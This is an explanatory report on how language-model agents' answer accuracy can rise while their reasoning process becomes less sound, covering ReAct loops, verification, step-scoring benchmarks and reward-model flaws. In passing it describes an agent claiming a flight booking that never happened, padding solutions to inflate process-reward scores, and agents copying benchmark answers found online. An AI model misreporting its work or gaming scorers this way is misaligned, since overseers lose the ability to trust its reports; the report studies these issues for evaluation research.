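# Why exploration without verification can improve a language-model agent's answers while making its process less correct

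## What does an agent do between the question and the answer?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training and what the user typed. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, and read the results before it answers. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and research products that read many web pages before writing a report.

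*Answer accuracy* is the share of tasks on which an agent's final answer matches a reference answer. *Process correctness* is the extent to which the agent's steps are valid, complete and supported by what it observed. The two often go together, but an agent can reach the right answer through faulty steps, and it can still get the answer wrong when its steps are sound.

### Plain reasoning

An agent is usually compared with the same model without tools. In *plain reasoning*, which researchers call chain-of-thought, the model writes out its steps and then answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answers directly, it gives 27. When the prompt contains a similar problem with its working shown, the model writes that 23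 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

The model produces each step from text that includes the steps it has already written, so writing them out can help, but an early mistake can make every later step wrong. The model gets no outside information along the way. If it recalls a false fact in its first line, it can compare that fact only with other things it recalls.

Process correctness is a property of the agent's written steps, which do not directly show the computation inside the model. Wei and colleagues described such steps only as suggesting how the model might have reached its answer.

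### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, joined written reasoning to tool use. They compared the combination with plain reasoning on questions about Wikipedia, with mixed results, and the pattern became the template for later agents. One pass through a ReAct loop goes like this:

1. The model writes a thought, for example that it must first find out who built a bridge and then where that person came from.
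2. The model writes an action, which is a tool call in a fixed format. The Wikipedia version had three. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a page, or a list of similar titles if no such page existed. *Lookup* returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string. *Finish* handed in an answer.
3. The program around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text. This result is the observation.
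4. The model reads everything so far and writes the next thought. The loop ends when the action is *finish*.

Yao and colleagues also describe this formally. At step *t* the agent has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, which holds all earlier actions and observations, and it draws its next action from a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*). An ordinary agent chooses from a set *A* of actions in its environment. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought *â<sub>t</sub>* is an action from *L*. It doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, and only extends the context to *c<sub>t+1</sub>* = (*c<sub>t</sub>*, *â<sub>t</sub>*). A guess the model wrote as a thought and a sentence the tool fetched from Wikipedia therefore both end up in the context, and the agent's next action depends on both.

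Current agents keep the loop but drop some of the format, including the special *finish* action. The AI company Anthropic describes the cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the Claude models. The model responds with text, tool calls or both, the kit runs the calls and feeds back the results, and this repeats until the model responds without any tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same ending for OpenAI's coding agent, in which the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call.

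A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in this sense and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent can end its trajectory by saying it has booked the flight even if the airline's database holds no reservation.

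In the basic loop, one model makes all the decisions. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) lists four jobs that ReAct gives this model: choosing the strategy, choosing each action, formatting the action, and judging whether the result is good enough. No other component can reject the result. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but a cap stops a run regardless of its quality. Some products offer a separate check. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, its coding agent Claude Code ordinarily stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context from the user. With the optional */goal* command, a separate evaluator model checks a condition set by the user each time the main model tries to stop, and sends the main model back to work until the condition is met or the turns run out.

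### Exploration and verification

The steps in an agent's trajectory can explore or verify. *Exploration* steps look for new information or candidate answers, for example by searching, opening pages, or trying values in code. *Verification* steps test whether a result the agent already has is right. A step counts as verification if it could have shown an earlier result to be wrong, regardless of which tool it uses.

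In an example session in Anthropic's documentation, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the suite again, and this time everything passes. The first run was exploration, because the agent had not yet produced anything for the tests to check. Running the same command again checked the edit, since a failure would have exposed a bad one.

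A step verifies a result only if it could have shown that result to be wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Heo et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent checks the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation, and both match what it believed. The split is still wrong, because one guest had cancelled by message. Looking up the bill could have exposed a wrong amount, but neither lookup could have exposed a wrong headcount. Verification therefore has to be judged separately for each result. In this case the agent verified the amount but not the attendance, however many steps it took.

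Four kinds of step come up often enough in trajectories to sort in advance.

- A second search that repeats the first. With the same query and the same search engine, the agent will normally get the same pages back. If the first page concerned the wrong person, so will the second. This is not verification, unless the agent is testing whether something changeable, such as a price, has moved. A reworded query that could bring up a conflicting source is another matter.
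- Re-reading a source. This can show that the agent miscopied a date or overlooked a qualification, so it verifies the agent's reading. It cannot show that the source itself is mistaken.
- Re-running the same code. A program without randomness gives the same output for the same input, bug included. A re-run can catch a crash or a network fault. It leaves the method untested.
- Running an independent calculation. If the agent gets a total from a formula and then adds up the entries directly, a mismatch reveals that something is wrong. This is verification, up to a limit: if the agent misread one of the entries, both methods will agree on the same wrong total.

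*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes much the same requirements in its instructions for a model that was to demonstrate good checking. For each new check, the model had to state which observation would distinguish a pass from a fail, and it was not allowed to take the expected result from the code it was checking.

Researchers draw the line between exploration and verification in different places, which matters when comparing their figures. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses nearly the same test as this report, labeling a sentence as a check only if it aims to confirm or refute something the model has already stated. Luo and colleagues count a check only once the agent has a complete solution it could submit, and they require outside evidence, so a remark that the solution looks correct does not qualify. Their rule therefore excludes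 checks on half-finished results, which this report counts as verification. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels informative steps off the main path to success "exploratory", including an extra validation of an unresolved risk, which would count here as verification.

A step can be unnecessary even if it could in principle turn up a surprise. For example, inspecting a key that the agent has no doubt about may add nothing. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026) uses a simulated task with a key and a door to examine whether an inspection supplies a fact that the agent needs for its choice, and whether the agent then uses the key it inspected.

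A *checking tool* is a tool or separate model that verifies work, such as a test suite, a calculator that redoes arithmetic the model did in text, or a second model that reviews the first one's work. Afoud and Wu distinguish two kinds, gates and judges. A gate is fixed program logic, such as a rule that the answer must occur somewhere in the retrieved text. It is cheap to run and consistent, but it misses any error its rule does not cover. A judge is a model that answers a single question, such as whether the evidence entails the answer. They distinguish both from a guard, which only controls the loop. A guard that blocks a repeated search saves money but does not check whether anything is correct.

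### One question, three trajectories

An agent might be asked which country the engineer of the Ostley viaduct came from. The bridge, people and pages in this example are all invented. The correct answer is Austria, because the engineer was Josef Pichler, a native of Graz.

In the *memory run*, the model uses plain reasoning. It writes that Thomas Rudd engineered the Ostley viaduct and came from Ireland, so the answer is Ireland. The inference is valid, but the answer is wrong because the first remembered fact, that Rudd engineered the viaduct, is false.

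In the *lucky run*, the model works in a ReAct loop. It searches for the viaduct and gets a page that gives the opening year as 1911 and the engineer as Josef Pichler. It writes that it now needs Pichler's origins and searches for his name. This returns a page about a composer called Josef Pichler, born in Linz, Austria, in 1902. The model writes that Pichler came from Austria and answers "Austria", which matches the reference answer. But the composer has nothing to do with the viaduct, and if he had come from Munich, the same steps would have produced "Germany". Every tool call in the run was exploration. The trajectory already contained evidence that the composer was not the engineer, since a man born in 1902 was at most nine when the viaduct opened, but no step compared the two dates.

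The *checked run* is identical up to the composer's page. The model then compares the dates in a thought and concludes that this may be a different man. It looks up "viaduct" on the page and finds no match. It searches again, for Josef Pichler the engineer, and gets a page about a man born in Graz in 1868 whose list of works includes the Ostley viaduct. It finishes with "Austria". Comparing the dates was verification, and it needed no tool call because the agent already had both observations. Looking up "viaduct" was also verification, while the new search was exploration. Checking the list of works for the viaduct was verification again, because its absence would have counted against the new candidate.

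Afoud and Wu show a mix-up of this kind in a real run. On a four-step question about a navigator, the agent chose the wrong man at the second step and carried the error into the third. Their gates passed each step's result because it was non-empty, of the right type and present in a retrieved paragraph. A similar gate would have passed the lucky run, since the word "Austria" appears on the composer's page.

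A *procedural error* is a wrong, missing or unjustified step, whether or not the final answer is right. The memory run contains one, the false fact about Rudd. In the lucky run, the agent assumes without justification that a shared name means a shared identity. Its error was relying on the composer's page without establishing whose page it was, not opening the page, which the agent in the checked run also did. Scorers' rules differ on finer points, such as how much to penalise a mistake that the agent later repairs.

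The three runs fill three of the four possible combinations of answer and process:

| | Process sound | Process unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Supported correct answer (the checked run) | Unsupported correct answer (the lucky run) |
| **Answer wrong** | Sound steps from a bad source (the engineer's own page misstates his birthplace) | Ordinary failure (the memory run) |

The cell that matters most for what follows is the *unsupported correct answer*, a right final answer that the agent's own evidence and steps do not establish. Yao and colleagues used "false positive" for a similar case, a right answer with invented reasoning or facts behind it. This can happen without tools. If the model in the memory run had misremembered the Irishman as an Austrian, it would have reached an unsupported correct answer by reasoning alone. A score for answer accuracy gives full marks to both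 a lucky run and a checked one.

A model often gets more final answers right with tools than by plain reasoning, but the steps behind those answers can be less sound. The puzzle is how one loop can have both effects.

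## How is the correctness of an agent's steps measured?

Researchers grade a final answer by comparing it with a reference, but to grade the process they have to divide the run into steps and judge each one. The result depends on how they divide the run and how they judge the steps.

Even dividing a solution into steps is awkward. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 written solutions to maths problems and asked experts to find the earliest mistake in each. Some models had broken their solutions into many short fragments, while others had packed several deductions into one paragraph, so a language model first moved the paragraph breaks to give each complete step its own paragraph. With agents, researchers often treat each message from the model, including any tool call in it, as a step. Such a step can contain a whole program, whereas a step of plain reasoning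 may be a single line of algebra.

### The share of correct steps

The simplest measure is the share of steps that are correct, *C* / (*C* + *W*), where *C* is the number of correct steps in a run and *W* is the number of wrong ones. Agents complicate this because they also take steps that are neither, such as a reasonable search that returns nothing useful.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives exploratory steps a separate label. It contains 1,000 trajectories from five models on 200 tasks, and human annotators labelled all 8,509 steps. The tasks came from four existing benchmarks and included Wikipedia questions, web research, function calls and customer service. A step got +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. For example, opening a valid web address that turned out to be dead counted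 as neutral, and misreading a tool's output counted as wrong. After a mistake, the annotators also marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, and this might have biased them towards the same answers. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, so the suggestions probably had little effect.

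The labels confirm that a run's outcome does not establish whether each of its steps was correct. Depending on the benchmark, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps in successful runs were wrong, and between 25.5% and 64.3% of steps in failed runs were correct. The answer in a successful run can still be supported despite a wrong step, because the agent may have corrected the mistake before answering.

Fan and colleagues also found that weaker agents can score higher on step correctness than their success rates would suggest. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks it tended to stop early, before it could make more mistakes. The rule about dependent steps strengthens this effect because it counts steps that rely on a mistake as incorrect. Suppose two agents each take two correct steps, make the same mistake,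 and fail the task. The one that stops after the mistake scores 2/3, or 67%, while the one that takes seven more steps relying on it scores 2/10, or 20%.

### How neutral steps can create a gap

Suppose an agent takes 10 steps, of which 6 are correct, 2 neutral and 2 wrong. The same model, reasoning without tools, writes a 4-step solution with 3 correct steps and 1 wrong step. There are at least three ways to score the two runs. *N* is the number of neutral steps in a run.

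| Treatment of neutral steps | Formula | Agent | Plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count against the run | *C* / (*C* + *N* + *W*) | 60% | 75% |
| Leave out | *C* / (*C* + *W*) | 75% | 75% |
| Count as acceptable | (*C* + *N*) / (*C* + *N* + *W*) | 80% | 75% |

For the same two runs, the agent can score 15 points below plain reasoning, level with it or 5 points above it, depending on how neutral steps are counted. This choice affects the agent more because its searches can come back empty, while plain reasoning's only neutral steps are ones such as restating the problem.

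Counting a reasonable but fruitless search as a failure makes little sense when measuring whether steps are sound. But if neutral steps are left out, an agent with 6 correct steps, 2 wrong ones and 30 pointless ones still scores 75%. It is probably best to report the numbers of correct, wrong and neutral steps, so that readers can see whether an agent made more mistakes or only looked in more places.

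### Whether there is a mistake, and where

A stricter measure scores a method by the share of its runs in which every step is correct. This score can differ greatly from answer accuracy, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 18.8% on the harder MATH set. The share rose to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which both contain olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models available in 2024 that worked without tools, so right answers with faulty steps also occur outside agents.

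This measure penalizes long runs. If every step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a 4-step run has no errors 81% of the time and a 10-step run 60% of the time. The measure also counts a run as incorrect if the agent made a mistake and then fixed it.

Zheng and colleagues labeled each solution with the index of its first wrong step, counting from 0, or with −1 if there was none. They stopped at the first error because experts can reasonably disagree about whether later steps are correct, for example when a solution gets *x* = 2 instead of 3 and then does flawless algebra with the 2. But the index doesn't show whether a solution recovers from its error, and it is hard to compare across solutions of different lengths, since an error at index 3 is in the last step of a 4-step solution but less than halfway through a 10-step one. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes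 labeling the later steps too, counting a step as wrong if it builds on the mistake and as correct if it fixes the mistake or begins a sound new approach.

Some published figures with similar names measure how well a judge model finds errors rather than how correct an agent's steps are. ProcessBench's headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses F1 this way. The two accuracy scores in AgentProcessBench also measure judges. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on, matched 81.6% of the human step labels but agreed with the annotators about the first error in only 65.8% of trajectories.

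### Comparison with a reference solution

None of the measures so far count a step that the model should have taken but didn't, unless an annotator marks the gap as an error. The *miss rate*, defined in *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), is the number of reference steps missing from a solution divided by the number of steps in the reference. In the viaduct example, a reference might have three steps: find the engineer's name, establish which Josef Pichler he was, and find that man's birthplace. The lucky run never established the identity, so its miss rate is at least one third. However, the miss rate ignores anything beyond the reference steps, so a solution that contained all of them along with several false statements would have a miss rate of zero.

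For agents, the reference is often a list of tool calls. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) measures the share of reference calls that the agent made with matching parameters, and the share of the agent's task-relevant calls that match the reference. The second share falls when the agent makes relevant calls that are not in the reference, even though some of them may be useful.

All such measures share the weakness that a reference solution usually shows one route when there may be others. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the miss rate can therefore penalize a valid solution, and *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same criticism of agent benchmarks that rely on a single reference path. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) offers one remedy by telling its judge that the reference is one possible path and asking it to accept other tools or another order if they satisfy the task.

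A checklist is looser than a full reference path but still prescribes part of the process. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions for each of 20 tasks, such as whether the agent had looked up a race calendar, and scored the agent by the share answered yes. A weighted version penalised skipping important steps more heavily. On one task, GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 because it added up some numbers itself when the checklist required code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. The study is small, but it shows that following a procedure is different from reasoning soundly. A checklist that requires tools would also fail an agent that reasons without them, however sound its reasoning.

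### Support from retrieved evidence

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores a trajectory without a reference path. It stores each tool call, its input and its result in an "evidence bank". A judge model then checks whether each thought follows from the evidence gathered before it. If *H<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when the thought at step *t* lacks support and 0 otherwise, the share of unsupported thoughts in a run of *n* steps is (*H*<sub>1</sub> + … + *H<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*.

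They also define efficiency as the number of pieces of evidence needed to deduce the answer, divided by the number collected. To test this measure, they took correct, efficient runs that differed only in the order of their tool calls, so a good scorer should give them all close to 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, their method averaged 98.7. An earlier method, PIPA, which checks each state of the run for consistency with the previous ones, averaged 77.3 and varied much more from run to run.

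Efficiency is a poor guide to soundness, though. In the lucky run, the agent retrieved two pages and used both, so a judge that overlooked the mistaken identity would give it 100%. In the checked run, the agent collected four pieces of evidence: the viaduct page, the composer's page, the failed lookup on that page and the engineer's page. Only the first and last are needed to deduce the answer, so this run would score 50%, with the check that caught the mistake counted as waste.

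The support score also has gaps. A careless judge could pass the lucky run, as a simple gate would, and an agent that does very little can score well. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B had an overall accuracy of about 1.5% but averaged 99.9% for avoiding unsupported thoughts, because it stopped when it could not proceed.

The definition of an unsupported thought is a bigger problem when comparing an agent with plain reasoning. Kim and colleagues count a thought as unsupported if it relies on the model's internal knowledge, even when that knowledge is correct. This suits a test of tool use, but a model without tools has an empty evidence bank, so almost any fact it recalled would count as unsupported. Support also doesn't show that the agent relied on the evidence. Researchers can test that only by altering the evidence and running the agent again.

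### Process reward models and judge models

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. It gives step *i* a score *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the researcher combines the scores into one number, usually by taking their average, minimum or product.

With the average, the length of a solution matters in an odd way. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out what happens when someone adds *m* steps that merely restate earlier ones to a solution of *k* steps. If the original steps average *r̄* and the added ones average *r̄*<sub>add</sub>, the score changes by

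*m* / (*k* + *m*) × (*r̄*<sub>add</sub> − *r̄*).

When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, padding can raise it without improving the reasoning. For example, adding four restatements that score 0.90 each to four steps that average 0.70 raises the solution's score to 0.80. Shihab and colleagues added padding, including redundant checks, to 4,687 maths solutions. This raised the score from the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions. With another such model, RLHFlow-PRM, it did so on 1.9%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the scorer.

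Taking the minimum of the step scores rates a solution by its weakest step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this fails once a model can go back and correct itself, since a sound final answer may follow a temporary error. Multiplying the step scores has the same problem and also favours short runs, because each additional score below 1 makes the product smaller.

Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolComp* that the way step scores are combined can matter a lot when a process reward model picks the best of 30 agent runs. Picking the run with the highest single step score gave the right answer 60.25% of the time, compared with 25.74% for the average score, 23.68% for the minimum and 23.06% for the product. The highest score tended to come late in a run, where it was a good sign that the agent had recovered and finished the task. It is therefore useful for choosing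 a run but nearly useless for measuring process correctness, because it can be high even when many other steps are wrong.

A judge model can instead compare two whole solutions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues showed a judge one solution written with tools and one written without, in random order, and asked which had fewer errors. A method's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins. This measure avoids having to divide runs into steps, but it shows only how methods compare with each other. Two methods can each win half their comparisons whether both make few errors or many, and a win by one trivial error counts as much as a win by five serious ones.

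ToolComp's step-level test also uses pairs, which makes its best-known comparison easy to misread. The benchmark has 1,731 step labels and 485 prompts that each require several tool calls. For the labels, a model proposed a plan and then ReAct steps, and a human marked each as correct or incorrect. The human rewrote any incorrect step and the model continued from the corrected version, so earlier mistakes did not affect later labels. Nath and colleagues then tested 16 models in two ways. When the models solved the tasks themselves, they got 46.64% of final answers right on average. When they had to choose between a faulty step and the human's correction, they chose the correction 67.54% of the time on average.

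The step score measures how well the models recognised a correction, not how often their own steps were right, so the 21-point gap doesn't show that they took mostly good steps and then got the answer wrong. The step score also has a higher baseline, because ties earned half a point and a model that always declared a tie would have scored 50%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.63% on the steps and 12.81% on the answers. Models that did better on one test tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of 0.63.

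### Errors in the scorers

Automatic scorers also make mistakes, some of which would affect agents more. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested three open models on worked solutions to simple equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. A solution would usually start by subtracting 2*x* from both sides, but an unusual valid one might double both sides first. The models accepted 92% to 98% of valid solutions in the usual form but rejected 75.6% to 85.3% of valid ones in an unusual form. On the full unusual set, which also included faulty solutions, they correctly located the first error, or reported that there was none, in only 14% to 24% of cases.

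Taking a majority vote over seven attempts often made the judgments less accurate. For all three models, accuracy in judging whether the final answer was right fell from around 70% to around 30%. If a judge's standard for what a solution should look like is wrong, asking it again mostly produces the same mistake. Extra training helped some models a great deal. The study covers only linear equations, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to web research or programming. Still, it gives a reason to worry about judging agents' steps, which may look less like a textbook solution than plain reasoning does.

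Long solutions are also harder to score accurately. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues, from theory and experiments, that process reward models become less reliable as the reasoning gets longer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested models without tools, and the process reward model scored GPT-4.1-mini at 93.0 and GPT-5 at only 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. They suspect that the scorer is unreliable on long, self-correcting solutions. Some of the difference could also reflect real errors, since GPT-5 probably solved harder problems, which offer more chances for mistakes. In AgentProcessBench, judges' accuracy at locating the first error dropped by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of trajectories.

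Scorers can also rate steps too highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because correct steps outnumber wrong ones in their training data. Some of the training labels are also wrong. A common way to label a step automatically is to have a model continue from it several times and measure how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that this can label a wrong step as correct because the model fixed the error later. Fan and colleagues found that general-purpose judges also overused the "correct" label, often giving it to neutral steps. In the 10-step example, labeling every neutral step as correct would produce a score of 80%, whichever formula the researcher had chosen.

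### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between an agent and plain reasoning should use the same model on the same problems, with access to tools as the only difference. It must also account for the two solving different problems. Suppose plain reasoning solves 40 easy problems, and the agent solves those and 20 hard ones. If a researcher scores the steps behind every right answer, the agent's average includes 20 problems that are more likely to produce faulty steps. ProcessBench's rise from 3.5% to 51.8% shows how large the effect of difficulty can be. It is cleaner to compare steps only on the 40 problems that both solved. The other 20 should be analyzed separately, because they are where the tools improved accuracy.

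Steps should be of similar size in both kinds of run, and the researcher should decide how to count neutral and repaired steps before seeing any scores. It helps to report the number of correct, neutral and wrong steps, the share of runs with no unrepaired error, and the number of runs that stopped early, so that an agent that gives up quickly isn't mistaken for a careful one.

Both methods should also be judged by a standard of evidence that they can meet. A fact recalled from memory should count as correct if it is true and the argument uses it properly. The same should hold for an agent, but anything it attributes to a source must also appear in that source. Whether the answer rests on retrieved evidence is worth measuring separately.

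Finally, people need to check the scorer against a sample of plain solutions and agent runs, including long and unusual ones, and report its error rate for each kind. If the scorer wrongly rejects 10% of valid steps in plain solutions and 25% in agent runs, two methods whose steps are all valid will appear to differ by 15 percentage points.

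## How can accuracy rise while the process gets worse?

A right answer can come from a sound run or an unsound one. A method can therefore have fewer sound runs and still score higher, if its unsound runs succeed often enough. A run counts as sound here if it contains no procedural error that the agent leaves unrepaired. Let *s* be the share of runs that are sound, *a* the share of sound runs that end in a right answer, and *b* the share of unsound runs that do. Then

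accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show plain reasoning and an exploring agent attempting the same 100 questions.

| | Plain reasoning | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound runs (*s*) | 60% | 50% |
| Right when sound (*a*) | 80% | 90% |
| Right when unsound (*b*) | 10% | 40% |
| Right answers from sound runs | 48 | 45 |
| Right answers from unsound runs | 4 | 20 |
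| Accuracy | 52% | 65% |

The agent has 10 fewer sound runs than plain reasoning but gets 13 more answers right. Its sound runs produce 3 fewer right answers, so the whole gain comes from its unsound runs. If the other numbers stay fixed, the agent beats plain reasoning only when more than 14% of its unsound runs reach the right answer. If 10% did, as in plain reasoning, the agent would get 50 answers right, 2 fewer than plain reasoning.

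The equation is a law of probability, so it holds for any agent and any yes-or-no definition of soundness. It shows that accuracy and soundness can move in opposite directions. To learn whether tools have this effect, researchers have to measure whether the same model has fewer sound runs with tools and whether its unsound runs succeed more often. The equation also doesn't show that a faulty step helped the agent reach its answer, because the mistake may not have affected the result.

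*b* differs from the share of right answers that come from unsound runs. In the example, *b* is 40% for the agent, but 20 of its 65 right answers, or 31%, come from unsound runs. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports the second kind of figure. Across three small models, 50% to 69% of right answers had flawed reasoning. Calculating *b* would also require knowing how many wrong answers had flawed reasoning.

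### The equation with real numbers

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports enough data to fill in the equation for real models, although the models had no tools. The study gave 15 models written arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps and checked both the final value and the intermediate values they wrote down. The table compares two models of the same size, using only runs with visible intermediate values. The third row is calculated from the published numbers.

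| | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| All steps correct (*s*) | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| Right when all steps correct (*a*) | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| Right despite a wrong step (*b*) | 29.2% | 22.4% |
| Accuracy | 47.2% | 42.9% |

Ministral carried out the whole procedure correctly less often than Qwen3, yet it gave more right answers. However, the comparison of their procedures depends on how strictly one defines a correct step. Panda and colleagues counted a step as wrong if its value was off by more than 0.1%. By that rule, Ministral got through 52.0% of a procedure on average before its first error, and Qwen3 got through 55.9%. With a tolerance of 1%, Ministral was ahead, at 78.7% to Qwen3's 67.4%. Many of its "wrong" steps were evidently small approximations, so the contrast between the two models may largely reflect rounding.

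For retrieval, *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) provides rough stand-ins for *a* and *b*. It tested a system that searches repeatedly on scientific questions that require a chain of facts. Accuracy was 85.9% when the system found something about most links in the chain and the text supported them well. When both coverage of the links and support for them were poor, accuracy was still 30.6%. These cases are grouped by the quality of the evidence, not the reasoning, and a model can misuse good evidence or fill a gap correctly from memory. Still, the figures suggest that *b* can be well above zero.

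### How unsound runs reach right answers

This happens most directly when a search returns the answer without the steps that should lead to it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent finds a web page containing both the test question and its reference answer and only has to copy the answer. Ordinary pages can have a similar effect. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) gives the example of a question about the father of someone called Kane. A page may mention Kane and the right man together in an unrelated context, and an agent can pick up the man's name without establishing that he is Kane's father.

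*From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 34 questions that a system answered correctly without retrieving every fact in the intended chain. In 26 cases, the system took a shortcut through a passage that contained the answer. On one question, it correctly identified a film with a certain actress and a certain character's daughter after retrieving only one of the three links in the chain. In the other 8 cases, the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text, so the model must have supplied it from memory. Some of the 26 shortcuts may have been sound, because a single passage can sometimes establish the answer.

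Several routes can also lead to the same answer. In the viaduct example, the agent confused two men called Josef Pichler, but both were Austrian. If a quarter of the people an agent might mistake for the engineer were Austrian, picking one of them at random would give the right country a quarter of the time.

Short answers from a small set are also easier to reach by elimination. An agent that guesses among ten countries has a 10% chance of being right. If its searches rule out eight of them, its chance rises to 50%, although it still has no reason to prefer one of the remaining two. *From Crawled to Published* found this kind of guessing on LOONG, a benchmark of questions about long documents. In five cases, the system answered correctly without having retrieved any of the relevant values. An agent can also use code to try values until one fits, then report the number without a derivation.

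Exploration can also raise *a*. A sound argument from an outdated fact gives a wrong answer, and a search can replace that fact with a current one. So a gain in accuracy doesn't by itself suggest that the agent got lucky. In the invented example, raising *a* from 80% to 90% accounts for 5 of the agent's 65 right answers.

### How extra steps affect soundness

Agents usually take more steps than plain reasoning, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. In the earlier example with 95% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run fell from 81% over 4 steps (0.95<sup>4</sup>) to 60% over 10 (0.95<sup>10</sup>). But tools can also make individual steps more reliable. Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 2% would make a 10-step run flawless about as often as the 4-step run. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't determine whether tools lower *s*.

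In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind this calculation: errors are independent, every step is equally reliable, and the model never corrects itself. To test how models behave in practice, they gave them a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They edited the record of earlier turns to control how many past totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and making the models larger did not help. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on, so it may be weaker in current agents, which mostly use reasoning models.

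There is some evidence of dependence in real tool use too. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on office and software tasks. After a model called a tool that most successful runs on the task had not used, it was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so again on its next call. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. However, an unusual call isn't necessarily an error, and an agent following a different but valid plan may well make several in a row.

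Errors that lead to further errors matter less for *s* than one might expect. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a general formula that doesn't assume independence. Applied to errors, it says that the chance of a flawless run of *N* steps is

(1 − λ<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − λ<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − λ<sub>*N*</sub>),

where λ<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance of an error at step *t* if there have been none before. Nothing that happens after the first error enters the formula. So when one error makes the next more likely, the share of correct steps falls and the agent may find it harder to recover, but the number of flawless runs stays the same.

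The number of flawless runs does fall if steps get harder before the agent has made a mistake. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-8B the same chains of simple calculations at two lengths. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48 steps. In a follow-up experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps had little effect. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. An agent's context grows with every page it reads, so its later steps may be harder for a similar reason. However, Zhao's models had no tools, and a longer list of numbers isn't the same as a longer record of searches.

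Differences between questions have the opposite effect, so average step accuracy can make long runs look less sound than they are. Suppose each step is correct 99% of the time on half the questions and 80% of the time on the other half. If every step had the average accuracy of 89.5%, 33% of 10-step runs would be flawless. The actual figure is 51%, because most of the errors fall in runs on the harder half.

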